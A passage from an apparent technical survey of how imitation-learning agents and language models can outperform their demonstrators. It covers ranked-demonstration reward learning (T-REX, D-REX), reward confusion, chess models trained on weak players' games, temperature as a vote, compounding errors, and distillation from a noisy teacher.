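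On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best of the nine worst attempts covered a distance of 12.5. T-REX reached 46.9 by crawling much as the demonstrations did, but faster. With better demonstrations, the best of which reached 89.9, T-REX reached 143.4, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 199.1. On the one-legged Hopper, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and T-REX covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 covered by an agent trained on the true reward. T-REX failed on the four-legged Ant, where it covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best of 40 attempts.

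The Atari tests used 12 ranked attempts per game, again from a partly trained agent, with the score hidden from the reward network. The clone in the table learned from the same recordings but had to infer the demonstrator's actions. The last column gives the results when the judgements of paid online workers replaced the true ranking.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
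|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 13 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 8 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 0 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 88 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while the clone scored below the average demonstration in all of them. A second baseline, GAIL, trains a policy until another network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. It beat the average demonstration only on Space Invaders. The T-REX figures somewhat overstate its typical performance, because each is the best of three training runs, chosen by true score.

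The complete failure was Hero, in which the player must find a way through a maze while blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. Results were similar when T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players. It beat the best human attempt on Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 on Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Both are maze games with competing objectives.

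T-REX's very high Q*bert score is weak evidence that it learned the aim of the game. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the policy had learned to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations.

T-REX tolerated some errors in the ranking. On Hopper, performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. The online workers, who ranked each pair by majority vote, got more than 15 per cent wrong in most games, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight. The workers' accuracy alone does not predict T-REX's performance very well. With 63 per cent of pairs ranked correctly on Beam Rider, T-REX did as well as with the true ranking, but with 59 per cent on Enduro it scored almost nothing.

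Brown and colleagues also ranked the walkers' attempts by time, assuming that the agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. T-REX again beat the best demonstration on HalfCheetah and Hopper at every level of demonstration quality. Ranking by time requires recordings of a demonstrator who is still improving.

### Making the ranking with noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which does not need demonstrations that are already ranked. D-REX first trains an ordinary clone. It then runs the clone several times, replacing a share $\eta$ of its actions with random ones, and ranks runs with less noise higher. Finally, it applies T-REX to the ranked runs.

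The method assumes that the clone is clearly better than random play and that more noise makes it worse. Under simplifying assumptions, including a large choice of actions and the same chance $\beta$ of a correct action in every state, a run of $T$ steps contains on average

$$T\,\big(1-\beta(1-\eta)\big)$$

mistakes. A clone that acts correctly 60 per cent of the time makes 40 mistakes in 100 steps, 70 when half its actions are random, and 100 when all of them are. The researchers checked the assumption on two walkers and seven Atari games, and performance did fall almost steadily as they added noise. A consistent bad habit should still be a problem, however. Noise breaks up the habit along with the skill, so the learned reward may treat both as desirable.

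D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, using one demonstration for each walker and ten for each game. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the best demonstration, and 95 on Breakout, compared with 59. On Pong it scored −9.5, below both the clone (8.6) and the best demonstration (14).

Sometimes the agent would sit at the start screen and collect a small predicted reward for staying alive, so the researchers added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last.

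They also trained an agent whose only reward was one point for every time step. It scored 5,584 on Beam Rider, 69 on Breakout and 17,074 on Q*bert, beating the best demonstration in all three games. In these games, long training on almost any sensible reward seems to be enough to beat a poor demonstrator. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for the learned reward, because a player can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing. The survival agent scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest, while D-REX scored 248 and 801, and the best demonstrations scored 134 and 720.

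The same paper proves a sufficient condition for beating the average demonstration. Let $J^*$ be the best achievable score, $J_D$ the demonstrations' average, $\Delta$ the largest gap in feature totals between the learned policy and the optimal one, $e$ the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and $\gamma$ the factor by which each further step counts for less. If the reward is a suitably scaled weighted sum of features, plus this error, then the learned policy beats the demonstrations whenever

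$$J^* - J_D > \Delta + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

A worse demonstrator makes the left-hand side larger. An error of only 0.01 per state adds 2 to the right-hand side when $\gamma = 0.99$. The error term covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached.

### When the reward picks up the wrong feature

A ranking shows which attempts were better but not why. If the better attempts also tend to share an irrelevant feature, the reward learned from the ranking can favour that feature instead of what made them better. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to treat running right as the goal instead of getting the coin.

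Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage this does in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The team included Daniel Brown, first author on the T-REX and D-REX papers. They trained reward networks on 52,326 ranked pairs of attempts for each of three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They generated the attempts by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, and ranked each pair by the true reward. These conditions were favourable, since the data included fully expert attempts and the network's inputs contained all the relevant information.

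| Task | Correct on new pairs (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

On every task, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher total than the successful one (45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher), so poor reinforcement learning does not explain the failures. The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast, because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data. In the feeding task, nearly every attempt had approached the mouth from the front, so the network rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction, past the mouth and behind the person's head.

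Both behaviours lie outside the data on which the network scored so well, and the policy learned them because they had the highest predicted reward. The same can happen when a language model is optimised too strongly against a reward model.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped greatly on Reacher. It did not help on the feeding task, where the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was also relevant. Penalising the policy for straying from the training data made the problem worse. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's own attempts over 50 rounds did not solve it either.

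HalfCheetah largely avoided this problem. With enough comparisons, the learned reward rated the expert at least about as high as the learned policy. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the network receives as an input. T-REX's success on the walker may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks where several things matter at once, and its failures on the maze games also suggest this.

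### Beating demonstrators without rankings

Rankings can be hard to obtain when demonstrators are good at different things, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead assumes a limit on how far the demonstrations fall short of optimal. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more generally that surpassing an expert requires an additional signal and an environment in which to use it.

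The signal can come from the goal itself. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider skilled operators limited by their equipment, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. Their method gives each demonstrated state a value based only on how many steps remained before the goal, and rewards the robot for moving to states of higher value.

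The method interpolates values for new states. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and, four steps later, rejoins it 4 steps from the goal. The three states in between count as 16, 12 and 8 steps away, so the robot earns reward at every step of the shortcut. On a real arm picking up an object, the policy took 12 seconds and a behaviour-cloned policy took 100. The method depends on demonstrations that reach the right goal, and it does not suit tasks without a clear end state.

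Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) return to an assumption like Syed and Schapire's in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They list costs for each task, such as a lunar lander's speed, tilt and distance from the landing pad, and train the policy to beat the demonstrations on every cost by a margin. When the policy beats a demonstration by that margin on one cost, the demonstration no longer affects training on that cost, so poor demonstrations gradually drop out of training.

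The main version of the method learned from 100 demonstrations by a partly trained agent on each of five tasks. It beat the average demonstration on all five, but beat the best one only on pole balancing and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah it scored 1,591, compared with 1,483 for the best demonstration. On the lander task it scored 268, while the demonstrations averaged 113 and the best scored 284.

T-REX did much worse in some of these tests, scoring −171 on the lander and 20 on a two-legged walker whose demonstrations averaged 891. The researchers did little tuning of any method, and T-REX improved on most tasks when its reward used the same list of costs. On Hopper, that version scored 2,657, the highest of any method they tried. Most methods did worse with human recordings of the lander. Those demonstrations averaged 173. Shah and colleagues' method scored 193, a clone scored −75, and T-REX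 scored −569.

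## Chess models trained on the games of weak players

A clone can also beat its demonstrators without reward, ranking or practice. Sometimes changing how it chooses among the actions it has learned to predict is enough.

An early example was Maia, a family of chess programs that researchers built to play like people rather than as well as possible. They trained nine neural networks on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the lowest band at 1100 to 1199 and the highest at 1900 to 1999. A rating estimates a player's strength from past results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the points in their games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that each network plays the move it rates most probable, without searching ahead.

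The programs were stronger than the players they copied. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a Lichess rating of 1487 for the Maia trained on the lowest band. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing it to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and colleagues, who proved that an exact copy of its demonstrators achieves their average score, started from this observation.

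### Greedy sampling as a vote

Suppose many people answer a question with five options. Each person has a 0.6 probability of being right, and their errors are spread evenly over the four wrong answers. The clone learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and each wrong answer 0.1. At temperature 1 it is right 60 per cent of the time, like the people it copied. With greedy sampling it is always right, because the right answer has the highest probability.

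Temperatures in between give results in between. The usual formula raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the right answer has a weight of 0.36 and the four wrong ones 0.01 each, so the clone is right 90 per cent of the time.

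Greedy sampling therefore works like a vote in which the most common answer wins, even without a majority. The vote helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose instead that everyone knows the answer to the same 60 per cent of questions and makes the same mistake on the other 40 per cent. Each person still scores 60 per cent, but the clone now scores 60 per cent too, at every temperature, because it has never seen the right answers to the rest.

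Greedy sampling can also lower the score. If 30 per cent of people know the answers to those hard questions and the other 70 per cent share the same wrong answers, the average person scores 72 per cent. A clone sampled at temperature 1 matches that on average, while a greedy clone always gives the shared wrong answers and scores 60 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a clone beats its best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the greedy clone does (Proposition 2). They also prove that if a single demonstrator usually acts optimally but sometimes picks an action at random, a greedy clone of that demonstrator always acts optimally (Proposition 3). The vote can therefore be among one person's many attempts instead of among many people.

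Proposition 4 covers $k$ demonstrators who each act perfectly on their own share of the situations and at random elsewhere. If a situation has $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible actions and one best action $y^*$, the clone's probability for the best action is

$$\hat f(y^* \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k\,|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

If one of ten demonstrators knows the best of 30 possible moves and the other nine guess uniformly at random, the best move has an average probability of 0.13 and every other move 0.03. A greedy clone, which plays the most probable move, therefore always finds the best one. This result depends on the guesses being random.

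### Training with a rating cap

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues made three datasets from about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023, containing only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on each. The three models, called ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, have 50 million parameters each and learn to predict the text of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The text includes the result of the game but not the board position, the rules or the players' ratings, and nothing in the training favours winning.

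To rate the models, the researchers needed opponents of known strength, so they first had the chess engine Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against three of the Maia programs. These games gave ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142 for Stockfish's skill levels 1, 3 and 5. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level and lost any game in which it could not produce a legal move in five tries.

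Near temperature 0, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the researchers also report about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Because the cap applies to even the best demonstrator, both models were rated above every player in their training data, but only at low temperatures. ChessFormer 1500 also reached about 1500, which only matched its strongest demonstrators.

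To find the source of the gain, the researchers then examined 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. In each position they also sampled 100 alternative moves at temperature 1, and they used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Chance of winning (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | Among its top three (%) | Among its top five (%) |
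|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8 | 22.6 | 44.0 | 56.3 |
| 0.75 | 38.8 | 25.1 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| 0.001 | 40.0 | 29.6 | 54.3 | 66.9 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was uneven, and a few positions improved by more than 5 points. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then making one serious blunder. Avoiding a few blunders over a game of about 38 moves can matter a great deal.

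The exact ratings are somewhat uncertain because they depend on a chain of comparisons from ChessFormer to Stockfish, then to Maia, and finally to people. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) reviewed tests of chess language models and found that no two papers used the same conditions. They warn against comparing the resulting ratings with each other or with Lichess ratings. The claim that a model passed its cap needs such a comparison, but a gap of 450 points or more leaves considerable room for error, and Maia shows a similar effect. The evidence for the effect of temperature is stronger because the same model played the same opponents.

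Lower temperatures also remove errors that no player made. A small network that has only partly learned the rules will give some probability to illegal or senseless moves, and at temperature 1 it will sometimes play them. Avoiding these moves probably accounts for some of the improvement between temperature 1 and 0, but it could only bring the model up to the level of its data, not past the cap.

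A clone may also copy its better demonstrators more than its worse ones. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found that a chess model of this kind learns to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict their next move. Adding a "player skill vector" to the model's internal activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. ChessFormer might likewise imitate the stronger players in its data when a game is well played. This could raise its play from the level of the average demonstrator to that of the best one, but again not beyond.

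### Why ChessFormer 1500 did not pass its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its data were less diverse. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random mistakes. Voting can remove only the random mistakes, so it cannot supply the skill that 1500-rated players lack.

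They checked this by sampling a million games from each dataset and finding the positions that came up more than 100 times. For each position $x$ they measured the spread of the moves $y$ that people played:

$$\frac{-\sum_y f(y \mid x)\log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. On average it fell as the cap rose, as the explanation predicts.

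This is fairly weak support because there are only three datasets, and most positions after about move 16 occur just once, so the measure leaves out much of the game. It also counts variety among good moves, so it is high when players choose evenly among four sound openings, even though there are no mistakes to cancel.

A small network may also be unable to play much better than 1500. Frisoni and colleagues fine-tuned models of the same size on the games of ten grandmasters, whose average rating was 2817. Despite learning from such strong players, the clones scored only 58 to 66 per cent against Stockfish's lowest level, which has an official rating of about 1320. They forfeited roughly 13 to 22 per cent of their games by making an illegal move.

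Size can't be the whole explanation either. Frisoni and colleagues also fine-tuned different starting models. Across the three ChessFormers, the results improved only slightly as the rating cap rose. They were clearly better when fine-tuning started from one of Karvonen's models, which has the same size but learned from games with no rating cap. This suggests that the networks still had room to benefit from better data.

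A larger model shows a similar pattern at a higher level. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a clone with 355 million parameters. With greedy sampling, it was considerably stronger than players rated below 2100 but lost 75 per cent of its games against players rated above 2400. Adding a search through possible continuations brought its strength to within an average of 49 rating points of its opponents'. Search provides information that voting can't, because it examines what each move leads to.

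### Mistakes that players share

Chess players of similar strength make many of the same mistakes. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, reports that the program predicts a player's exact move more than a quarter of the time even when that move is a terrible blunder. Random slips would not be this predictable. Anderson and colleagues show a position in which a pawn move to b6 is tempting but wrong. Maia predicts that players stop making this move only at a rating of around 1500, so a vote among 1100-rated players would probably choose it too.

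Human moves still vary a lot, so a vote could cancel out some mistakes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, which predicts human moves more accurately than any earlier system and matches 57.1 per cent of them. Despite its title, the paper is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' models. The moves Maia-3 fails to match include good alternatives as well as errors, so this figure does not show how many mistakes would cancel out.

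Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the removal of errors, not as evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions that a human expert could not find. A greedy clone chooses a good move only if that move is the most common choice in similar positions. The clone can still play a whole game better than any of its demonstrators, because few 1000-rated players get through a game without a blunder.

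Most positions in a real game never occurred in the training data, so they have no recorded moves to count as votes. The network has to generalise from similar positions, and the theory does not explain how well it will do so.

ChessFormer writes moves one character at a time, so greedy sampling picks the most likely next character, which may not begin the most popular move. Suppose 40 per cent of players would make the same queen move, while the other 60 per cent are evenly split among three knight moves. The queen move is the most popular, but a greedy model begins by writing "N", for knight. Language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they choose one token at a time and two excellent essays may have hardly a sentence in common.

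Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved the scores of several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. These questions have short answers, which makes them well suited to a vote. The test did not compare the models with the people they learned from, so it does not show that any model outperformed those people.

### Learning from specialists

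In Abreu and colleagues' framework, a model can outperform its best demonstrator by cancelling errors, drawing on specialists, or combining knowledge from several people. The framework leaves out the discovery of skills that none of the demonstrators had.

They tested all three routes in their fictional world, which has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. A language model made up the names, so the models they fine-tuned could not have seen the facts before. To test whether errors cancel out, they simulated 100 experts, each with true beliefs about only 20 per cent of the facts. A greedy clone of these experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 held random false beliefs that rarely coincided.

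A clone of several specialists can outperform each of them even without a vote. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right on 90 per cent of questions in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On an even mix of legal and medical questions, each scores 60 per cent. If each writes only about their own field, a clone of both scores 90 per cent on the same mix.

This works even at temperature 1, because the clone was trained on legal answers only from the lawyer and medical answers only from the doctor.

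The specialists don't have to keep strictly to their own fields. If the lawyer writes 80 per cent of the legal answers and the doctor writes the rest, the clone scores $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 78$ per cent on legal questions. If they each write half, the score drops to 60 per cent. A company that hires people to write example answers could therefore raise the ceiling by sending each prompt to someone who knows the subject.

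Abreu and colleagues tested this by dividing their facts into 5,000 topics. Each expert knew just 1 or 10 per cent of all the facts, but knew some topics better than others. An expert who was right about a share $s$ of a topic wrote down each fact in it with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how closely experts keep to what they know. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert writes 95 per cent of the facts in a topic where $s$ is 0.95, and 5 per cent where $s$ is 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.8$ these figures become 96 and 24 per cent, so many more errors enter the data. Accuracy rose steadily as $\alpha$ went from 0.8 to 1, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect.

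Abreu and colleagues present specialisation as a way to overcome shared misconceptions, which a vote can't remove. But the false beliefs in their experiment were again random, so errors cancelling out probably contributed to the result. It is unclear how well specialisation alone would work against a mistake that most non-specialists make.

Frisoni and colleagues found that keeping the demonstrators separate helped. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each grandmaster's games, combined five of the copies into one network, and trained a small component to choose which two to use at each stage of the computation. The combined network did not outperform the grandmasters, but it scored 69.7 per cent against Stockfish's lowest level, compared with 65.6 per cent for the best single copy. Combining copies trained on random shares of the same games worked less well.

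### Combining what different people know

Some questions need facts that no single demonstrator has. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film, and another which award that writer won. Abreu and colleagues' model answered about a third of such questions correctly without writing out any steps.

Their explanation is that training favours simple solutions. A model can store the answer to every two-step question separately, or it can store single facts and learn to chain them. Separate storage needs one entry for each two-step example in the training set $D$. Chaining needs at most one entry for each single fact in the set $F$, plus some fixed cost $c$ for the chaining itself. It is therefore the simpler solution if

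$$|D| \ge |F| + c.$$

Each two-step example in the training data combined two facts known to the same expert. As the researchers added more of these examples, accuracy on questions that combined facts from different experts rose steadily, as the argument predicts. But even with the largest set of 80,000 examples, well above the 54,500 single facts, the model still got about two-thirds of these questions wrong. Unless the mechanism for chaining facts is itself very complex, a preference for simplicity seems to be only part of the explanation.

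More examples would probably have helped, but each expert knows only so many connected facts, which limits the supply. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts in several ways raised accuracy from 34 to 37 per cent, while rewording the two-step examples made no difference. Letting the model write out the intermediate step helped much more. Abreu and colleagues point out that this splits a question no expert could answer into two, each of which the model can answer by drawing on a different expert.

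## Arithmetic and school mathematics learned from a teacher that makes slips

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model, but each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and one mistake can lead to more. A clone of a careful driver learns from recordings in which the car stays near the middle of its lane. If the clone steers slightly too far to the right, it ends up near the verge, which few recordings cover, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Similarly, a language model that has written one wrong subtotal has to continue a solution unlike those it learned from.

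### How fast errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that its demonstrator visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, the clone $\pi$ and the demonstrator $\pi^*$ satisfy

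$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. In the worst case, the clone never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is

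$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, this sum is 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for one of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. A clone that recovered immediately from every mistake would spoil, on average, only 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

One remedy is to collect advice about the clone's own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to do this. The clone attempts the task, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the dataset, retrains the clone on everything collected so far, and repeats. If the demonstrator could take over after any mistake and finish with at most $u$ extra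 loss, the clone's extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the task length and $\varepsilon$ is now the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. For a fixed $u$, this bound grows only in proportion to $T$.

The quadratic bound treats the error rate as fixed, but longer recordings also contain more examples to learn from. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra took this into account in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They assume that the demonstrator's policy is one of the $|\Pi|$ policies the learner can represent. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a clone trained on $n$ recordings falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most a constant times

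$$\frac{R\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length $T$ does not appear. For a mathematics answer that is simply right or wrong, $R$ is 1 however long the working is.

The result depends on the logarithm in the cloning loss. The log-probabilities of the actions in a recording sum to the log-probability of all the actions together, so minimising the loss fits whole recordings and not just single steps. A clone with error rate $\varepsilon$ per step departs from the demonstrator at least once in roughly a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of its $T$-step attempts. To keep that fraction small, the error rate has to fall as the recordings get longer, which offsets the accumulation of errors.

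Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a quadratic dependence on length is unavoidable in some tasks, even if the learner can question the demonstrator. Their setting is harder because the total reward grows with the number of steps and the learner must learn the right action for each step separately. They also note that on Ross and Bagnell's example, cloning makes no errors after a single recording. The example therefore shows how much a given error rate can reduce performance, but not that cloning would have that error rate.

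These results suggest that questioning the demonstrator has little advantage over copying good recordings. In practice, however, language models often learn more from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers than from copying the teacher's answers. This advantage also appears when student and teacher have the same architecture, so it can't be fully explained by students being too small to represent their teacher's policy.

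### A teacher with random slips

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose that the teacher's mistakes explain the difference. In their model, the teacher follows a good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

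Beliaev and colleagues use a formula of the same form to estimate demonstrators' expertise. An exact clone of this teacher would slip as often as the teacher does. Sriraman and colleagues instead measure the student against the clean policy $\pi^*$, so the student has to do better than its teacher.

Slip-free recordings quickly become rare as tasks get longer. With a 5 per cent slip rate per step, the share of 100-step recordings without a slip is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. At 200 steps, it is about one in 28,500.

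A recording with a slip may still be useful, unless the slip ruins everything after it. Sriraman and colleagues' proof uses a task in which it does. The task can be pictured as a corridor of 100 rooms, each with one door that leads onwards and others that lead to a dead end. The student already knows the right door in the first 99 rooms but has to choose between two doors in the last. The teacher knows which one is right, but any slip before the last room sends it into a dead end. Only about 0.6 per cent of its recordings get that far, and the others contain no information about the choice.

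For this task, the number of recordings that any method needs is at least of the order of

$$(1-\eta)^{-(T+1)},$$

even if the learner knows the slip rate and the noise distribution exactly. At a 5 per cent slip rate and 100 steps this is about 180, which is manageable. At 20 per cent it is about six billion.

If the student can ask questions, it can walk through the first 99 rooms itself and ask the teacher about the last. In this example, a slip there picks one of the two doors at random, so a teacher with a 5 per cent slip rate gives the right answer 97.5 per cent of the time, and the student needs to ask only a few times to identify the right door.

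Sriraman and colleagues prove that questioning helps in general. If the learner knows the noise, the number of attempts it needs to come within a distance $g$ of the clean policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{g^2(1-\eta)^2}.$$

Going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies this by four. At a 20 per cent slip rate, the same increase multiplies the number of recordings needed for the corridor by about five billion.

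They also prove a bound that does not depend on length at all, for a learner that does not know the noise. It requires that the clean policy always takes a single action in each situation and that the noise is spread out. If the noise gives no action a share above $m$, the teacher takes the right action with probability at least $1-\eta$ and any particular wrong one with probability at most $\eta m$. The bound holds if the slip rate is known to stay below a level that guarantees

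$$\eta(1+m) < 1,$$

which means that the right action is always the teacher's most common choice. This is the condition under which greedy sampling votes out errors, applied here to situations that the student reaches itself.

### Feedback on the student's own attempts

Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher model, usually by behaviour cloning on answers the teacher has written. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced a version in which the student learns from its own answers. The student writes an answer to a prompt by sampling at temperature 1. At every token, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the student's answer so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student writes new answers.

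There are two common ways of comparing the probabilities. The forward version draws a next token from the teacher at each point and trains the student to predict it with the ordinary cloning loss. The reverse version scores the student's own token $y$ by

$$A = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y)}$$

and makes the token more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is 0.47. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the score is −1.61.

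Sriraman and colleagues' variant, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), has the student write its attempts greedily, while the comparison with the teacher still uses the student's full range of probabilities. Greedy writing keeps the student's random slips out of the text the teacher has to comment on. The version in their proofs keeps a weight for every policy the student might adopt, which is impossible for a neural network, so they used ordinary gradient training in the experiments.

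### Adding 31 numbers

The first experiment used a task with a single correct answer at every step. The model received 31 numbers from 0 to 6 and had to write the running total after each one, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. For example, the correct totals for 5, 4 and 6 are 5, 2 and 1. The teacher was a small transformer that had learned to do this almost perfectly.

Sriraman and colleagues made a noisy teacher by replacing a teacher's output with a random digit 20 per cent of the time. After the first wrong total, every later digit was random. Although random digits are sometimes right by chance, only about 0.3 per cent of the noisy teacher's solutions had no errors. Its final answers would be right about 15 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

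With this teacher, both the forward and the reverse version of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, far above the teacher's own. Behaviour cloning and both standard versions of on-policy distillation learned nothing, even with 3 million examples. About 8,800 of the cloning examples would have been entirely correct. The clean teacher needed about 160,000 correct examples to reach perfect accuracy in its own training, which makes the failure of behaviour cloning less surprising.

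With a clean teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' result predicts. Forward on-policy distillation stayed near chance even with this teacher. In this setup, the teacher answered at random whenever the student had already made an error, so the student's sampling mistakes left it without useful feedback.

This rule favours NAIL. A real teacher could often carry on correctly from a wrong subtotal, or point out the mistake, and the standard methods might then work. Sriraman and colleagues describe the rule as pessimistic and chosen to test the theory. They also varied the number of steps from 3 to 31 and the noise from 0 to 20 per cent. NAIL was stable at almost all settings, while cloning got worse when solutions were long and slips were frequent. At some intermediate settings, a little noise helped cloning, probably because the student saw situations outside the usual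 path.

With the noisy teacher, NAIL also solved the task when the student sampled its attempts at low or moderate temperatures instead of decoding greedily, but higher temperatures hurt its performance.

### School mathematics

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The teacher was a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, and the student was a 270-million-parameter version that initially solved 9.09 per cent of the test problems. Every method trained on the same 400,000 prompts. Sampling the teacher at temperature 1 gave the "clean" demonstrator, which solved 59.89 per cent. Sampling it at temperature 4 gave the "noisy" one, which often wrote strings of random characters and solved none.

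With the clean teacher, the forward versions of NAIL and standard on-policy distillation both reached roughly 40 per cent, still well short of the teacher. The reverse versions did slightly worse, and behaviour cloning did much worse than all four. With the noisy teacher, which itself scored 0 per cent, cloning and both standard versions of distillation lowered the student's score from 9.09 per cent to 0, while both NAIL versions raised it.

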